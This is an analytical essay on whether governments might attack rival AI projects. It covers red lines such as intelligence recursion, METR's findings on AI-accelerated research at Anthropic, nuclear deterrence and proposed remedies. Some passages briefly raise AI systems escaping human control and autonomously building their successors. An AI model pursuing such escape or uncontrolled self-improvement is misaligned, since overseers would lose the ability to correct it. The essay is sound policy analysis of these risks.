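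Frelinger and Mueller disagree and want the American AI industry to be able to survive an attack. Timing probably matters more than either side acknowledges. A rival has little reason to start a war over a bunker when superintelligence seems ten years away, but if it seems one year away, the same bunker could look like the last stage of a bid for dominance. Hardening is therefore safest early, although it also seems least urgent then.

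Instead of building bunkers, a government could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its data centers. The same commenter called this "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilizing. A government can make the threat quickly, which leaves the rival no construction period in which to attack. But if the rival believes the threat, it loses its chance to stop the project, as it would if the bunkers were finished. If it doesn't believe the threat, an attack could lead to a war that neither side wanted.

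### Intelligence recursion as a red line

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and his coauthors propose is an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems research and build their successors. They see it as the most plausible route to superintelligence and as a time when humans could easily lose control. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing all the research.

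Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. Companies already want AI that writes software on its own, and that may be close to AI that does research on its own. A state could also cross the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. He adds that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for rivals to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe Abecassis as claiming that going from recursion to superintelligence could take days to weeks, though Abecassis gave no figure. They say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the process.

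MAIM requires a takeoff of moderate speed. As Delaney points out, China might not notice a very fast takeoff until it was too late, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, leaving China no reason to attack. A takeoff lasting months to years would suit MAIM fairly well, but a few months is not long to detect the recursion, decide what to do and try the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

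If a red line at recursion proves too late, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using the same inspections to enforce an earlier one. Abecassis also wants an earlier red line, perhaps a limit on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centers. Such a limit would be much easier to monitor, but it would delay many benefits of AI, and governments might be less willing to fight over a chip factory than over an AI about to overtake them.

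### What METR found at Anthropic

Some of the best public evidence on how close a recursion might be comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of this speedup, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speedup over the next year.

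The estimate is rough. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

METR measured a speed-up in research that people do with AI's help, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from fully autonomous research. It did not find a recursion. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. The speed-up so far shows that large gains are possible despite a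 shortage of computing power for experiments, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

Others expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that in 2027, AI working alone will be good enough that a company would prefer it to the best human researchers working without AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

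Even a steady speed-up could widen a lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the leader then doubled its pace while the follower kept to the old one, the gap after a year would equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the leader moved at 1.4 times the old pace, the gap would be about 11 months. In practice, the follower would also use AI in its research and might steal or copy some of the leader's work.

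METR's experience also suggests that a rival might struggle to tell whether a red line had been crossed. Its researchers had Anthropic's cooperation, yet they found that much of the most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. A foreign intelligence agency might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would still have to interpret them, possibly while its government was deciding whether to attack.

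## Would a government really attack over AI, and what would hold it back?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the chance of war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They assumed that rapid progress toward AGI would continue and examined three scenarios in which a government might attack. An attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI seemed more likely to them than an attack to prevent one.

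A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which it depends:

- **The expected shift in power.** A large, fast and lasting shift creates the most pressure. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state has time to catch up.
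- **How well an attack would work.** This depends on how much of the rival's AI industry the attacker can reach and how soon the rival could rebuild it.
- **What an attack would cost.** The main cost is whatever the rival does in return.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** Leaders may expect the rival to start a war once it is stronger, or to make excessive demands.

The risk of an attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Even then, they would have to believe they could attack without starting a general war that ruined them anyway.

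The last variable is how likely the trailing state thinks it is that its rival's project is a real threat. Britain also trails the United States in AI, but an attack isn't a concern because Britain trusts the United States. In the closing-window example, the trailing state put the chance of a real threat at 50%. If it trusted its rival more and put the chance at 10%, the expected loss would be 41 from attacking now and only 10 from waiting, however fast the window was closing.

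The finding that a country with an AGI monopoly is more likely to attack than a trailing country is a little surprising, because a leader that loses its monopoly may only return to parity, whereas a trailing country may fear for its survival. One possible explanation is that the leader no longer has to guess what AGI can do, and may be able to use it in the attack. A trailing country would be risking war over a system that might never work. But the United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly, and an attack by an AGI leader may also be very unlikely, even if it is more likely than an attack by a trailing country.

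### What nuclear weapons still protect

A trailing state also has less to fear if it has nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Today the United States can't safely invade it, and American pressure has not made it give up its weapons program.

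Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a country with a weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would therefore not let one nuclear power conquer another.

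To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. For the first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, while the defender added decoys. If the defender has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, since nobody can rehearse the whole operation.

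A cyberattack might disable the systems that carry orders to fire, but probably not for long. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The defender could also isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

A perfect defense looks even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably or fly among decoys, and a country could attack without missiles. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, so Fearon thinks they could get small nuclear devices across too. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia has also developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

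This is a strong argument that falling behind would not leave a nuclear power open to conquest, but some of the countermeasures are frightening. A government that discovered a foreign nuclear weapon hidden in one of its cities would be unlikely to consider the situation stable. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

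Rendall and colleagues object that superintelligence may be dangerous even if humans can't imagine how, citing a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't show that a government should attack. Fearon points out that if we are free to assume AGI can do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere.

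A bigger gap in the reassurance that nuclear weapons offer is that China's submarines, which can deter an American invasion, can't deter an AI that American engineers have lost control of. A government that feared such an AI might want to stop a rival's project even if it felt safe from the rival itself. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

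A government could not attack a nuclear power's AI industry without risking nuclear war. In the closing-window example, a larger loss from attacking was enough to make waiting the better choice. Suppose instead that the attacker loses nothing from a covert attack unless it leads to nuclear war, and that nuclear war is a loss of 1,000, compared with 100 for letting a dangerous project succeed. Attacking now then has an expected loss of 5, from the chance that the threat is real and the attack fails, plus 1,000 times the chance of nuclear war. Waiting has an expected loss of at most 50, so attacking makes sense only if the chance of nuclear war is below 4.5%.

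But if the leader thinks losing the AI race would be just as bad as a nuclear war, the acceptable chance rises to 45%. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, whose chapter follows Fearon's in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth about it. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, a president could still attack because advisers said a rival would soon be capable of one.

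Mueller separates the motive for an attack from the decision to carry it out. Many governments fear or hate each other, but wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, because deterrence usually works. Still, he blames major wars largely on poor decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information. Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they found the alternative intolerable. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way.

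For now, they don't seem to expect one. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that Chinese experts, by most accounts, saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views has good reason to follow the leader and copy its work. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

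The American government hasn't consistently acted as if everything depended on winning the AI race. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as evidence that the government is not fully committed to a race.

Doubt about superintelligence may not keep the peace for long, because it could disappear much faster than a submarine fleet. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They think a government would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's best AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an explosive rate. METR's October finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is far from evidence of explosive self-improvement,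 but it makes superintelligence harder to dismiss as science fiction.

Clark points out that explaining how powerful AI could become might make leaders more willing to attack, which is an awkward problem for anyone advising a government. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the US government has little influence over how AGI is described compared with companies that want to excite investors. Keeping leaders uninformed would be a bad solution, because they would underestimate the danger of losing control of AI and might panic when they finally understood what a rival was building.

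### What games and recent attacks can show

Players in a simulated AI race have sometimes been more willing to fight than these reasons for restraint would suggest. In Intelligence Rising, a board game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams represent governments and AI companies, and governments that fell behind sometimes turned to military action.

A game like this can reveal a path to war that planners had missed, but it can't show how likely that path is. War on the Rocks noted that no experiment can fully control for human players' different backgrounds and quirks, and that averaging over repeated games removes only some of their effects. The designers also have to decide what AGI can do. If the rules give its first owner control of the world, the other players have an obvious reason to attack, and the game is weak evidence of how leaders who don't share that assumption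 would act.

Mathematical models avoid the quirks but still depend on assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Repeating the game also does so, which is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating.

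Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its owners intend. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, by contrast, each side already prefers to hold back if the other does. The two models differ over how much a government would gain by exploiting a rival's restraint, and how Xi Jinping or an American president would value that gain can't be worked out mathematically.

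Real attacks on data centers aren't yet much evidence about this either. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers fit a different scenario that Mueller raised in 2025, in which countries already at war over something else attack each other's AI industries to gain leverage or weaken their enemy. His example was a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

Taiwan is especially worrying because it supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A government that would never start a war over a training run might still fight over Taiwan and, once at war, destroy data centers it would otherwise have left alone.

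The think tank CNAS has proposed that Washington consider striking Chinese data centers, which is evidence that the idea has reached mainstream policy circles. But the government, unlike CNAS, would have to deal with the retaliation. In the early 1960s, American officials got as far as contingency planning for attacks on China's nuclear program, but the United States did not carry them out.

### Which remedies relieve which pressure?

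The proposed remedies don't all reassure the same side. Some calm the owner of exposed data centers but do nothing for a state that is behind in AI, or even make its position look more desperate.

| Remedy | Trailing state, which fears a permanent lead | Leading state, which fears losing its lead | Owner of exposed data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the AI industry | May add pressure by closing the window | Little effect, unless the rival is protected too | Strong relief |
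| Threatening retaliation | Makes attacking costlier but leaves the fear | Same, if the rival can retaliate | Relief from open attacks, less from covert ones |
| Reassurance | Strong relief if it believes the promises | Some relief if both share the benefits of AI | Relief if the rival's promises are believable |
| AGI Rideout | Relief for the country that adopts it | Some relief, since losing the lead would be less dangerous | Strong relief |
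| Mazarr's restraint and resilience | Relief if progress is gradual | Some relief, mainly from pledges not to attack | Strong relief |

Protection includes air defenses, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity. Burdette and Demelash favor spreading AI development across many protected data centers, so that an attacker can't stop it by hitting a few. An owner has to pay for most of this in advance, and a determined attacker will look for whatever is still exposed. Also, if hacking a laboratory costs almost nothing, a rival may try even when it expects to fail.

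Mueller argues that protective measures shouldn't alarm a rival much, since most add little offensive power. This holds for a shelter around a power station, but sheltering an AI project raises the hardening dilemma again.

Threatening retaliation can be cheaper, especially for a country that already has a large military. But threatening to destroy only the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly give up its own data centers if the leader lost its better ones. A harsher threat is more frightening but less believable, particularly if the attack was small or nobody can prove who carried it out. Mueller therefore considers better tools for identifying attackers plainly desirable.

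He also mentions putting valuable facilities near civilians, which would make retaliation for an attack more believable but put those civilians in danger. The MAIM proposal favors remote sites, where sabotage would harm fewer civilians and so be easier to contemplate.

Reassurance deals most directly with the trailing state's fear of domination. The leader could share technology, let Chinese and American companies develop AI together, or be more open about its plans. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals pay more attention to actions than words, so a country racing as hard as it can will struggle to convince rivals that it is harmless. Promises work best when both sides keep receiving benefits they would lose by breaking them.

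Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, which requires less trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival's AI to escape control, so each has a reason to share such methods. Sharing them would help prevent AI from escaping control, a danger that nuclear deterrence does not address. It would do much less to reassure a Chinese leader who feared a superintelligence that obeyed Washington perfectly.

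Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to let the United States avoid disaster whether or not it wins the race. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. But the strategy mainly reassures the country that adopts it. If the United States is ahead and makes itself harder to attack, China will be just as afraid of being left behind unless it has a rideout strategy of its own.

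Mazarr goes further in trying to calm both sides. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience across society, including better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and preparations for disasters.

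Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than others. He also expects new discoveries to need years of testing and production before they change the balance of power. If so, neither government will face a single moment when it must attack or submit, and keeping pace will be a realistic goal. A fast intelligence recursion might make keeping pace unrealistic, and each side's effort to keep up could look to the other like a sprint for dominance. Even then, Mazarr thinks the pledges and the resilience would absorb some of the shock.

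His pledges also matter because American proposals can easily neglect the danger of an attack by a country that already has AGI. Burdette and Demelash think such an attack is relatively more likely than one by a worried rival, yet much of the advice is about protecting the United States from the rival. If the United States is the country with AGI, China's ability to retaliate might restrain it, but better-protected American data centers won't. An American promise not to attack might also restrain it, although Washington would be most tempted to break that promise just as its monopoly was about to end.
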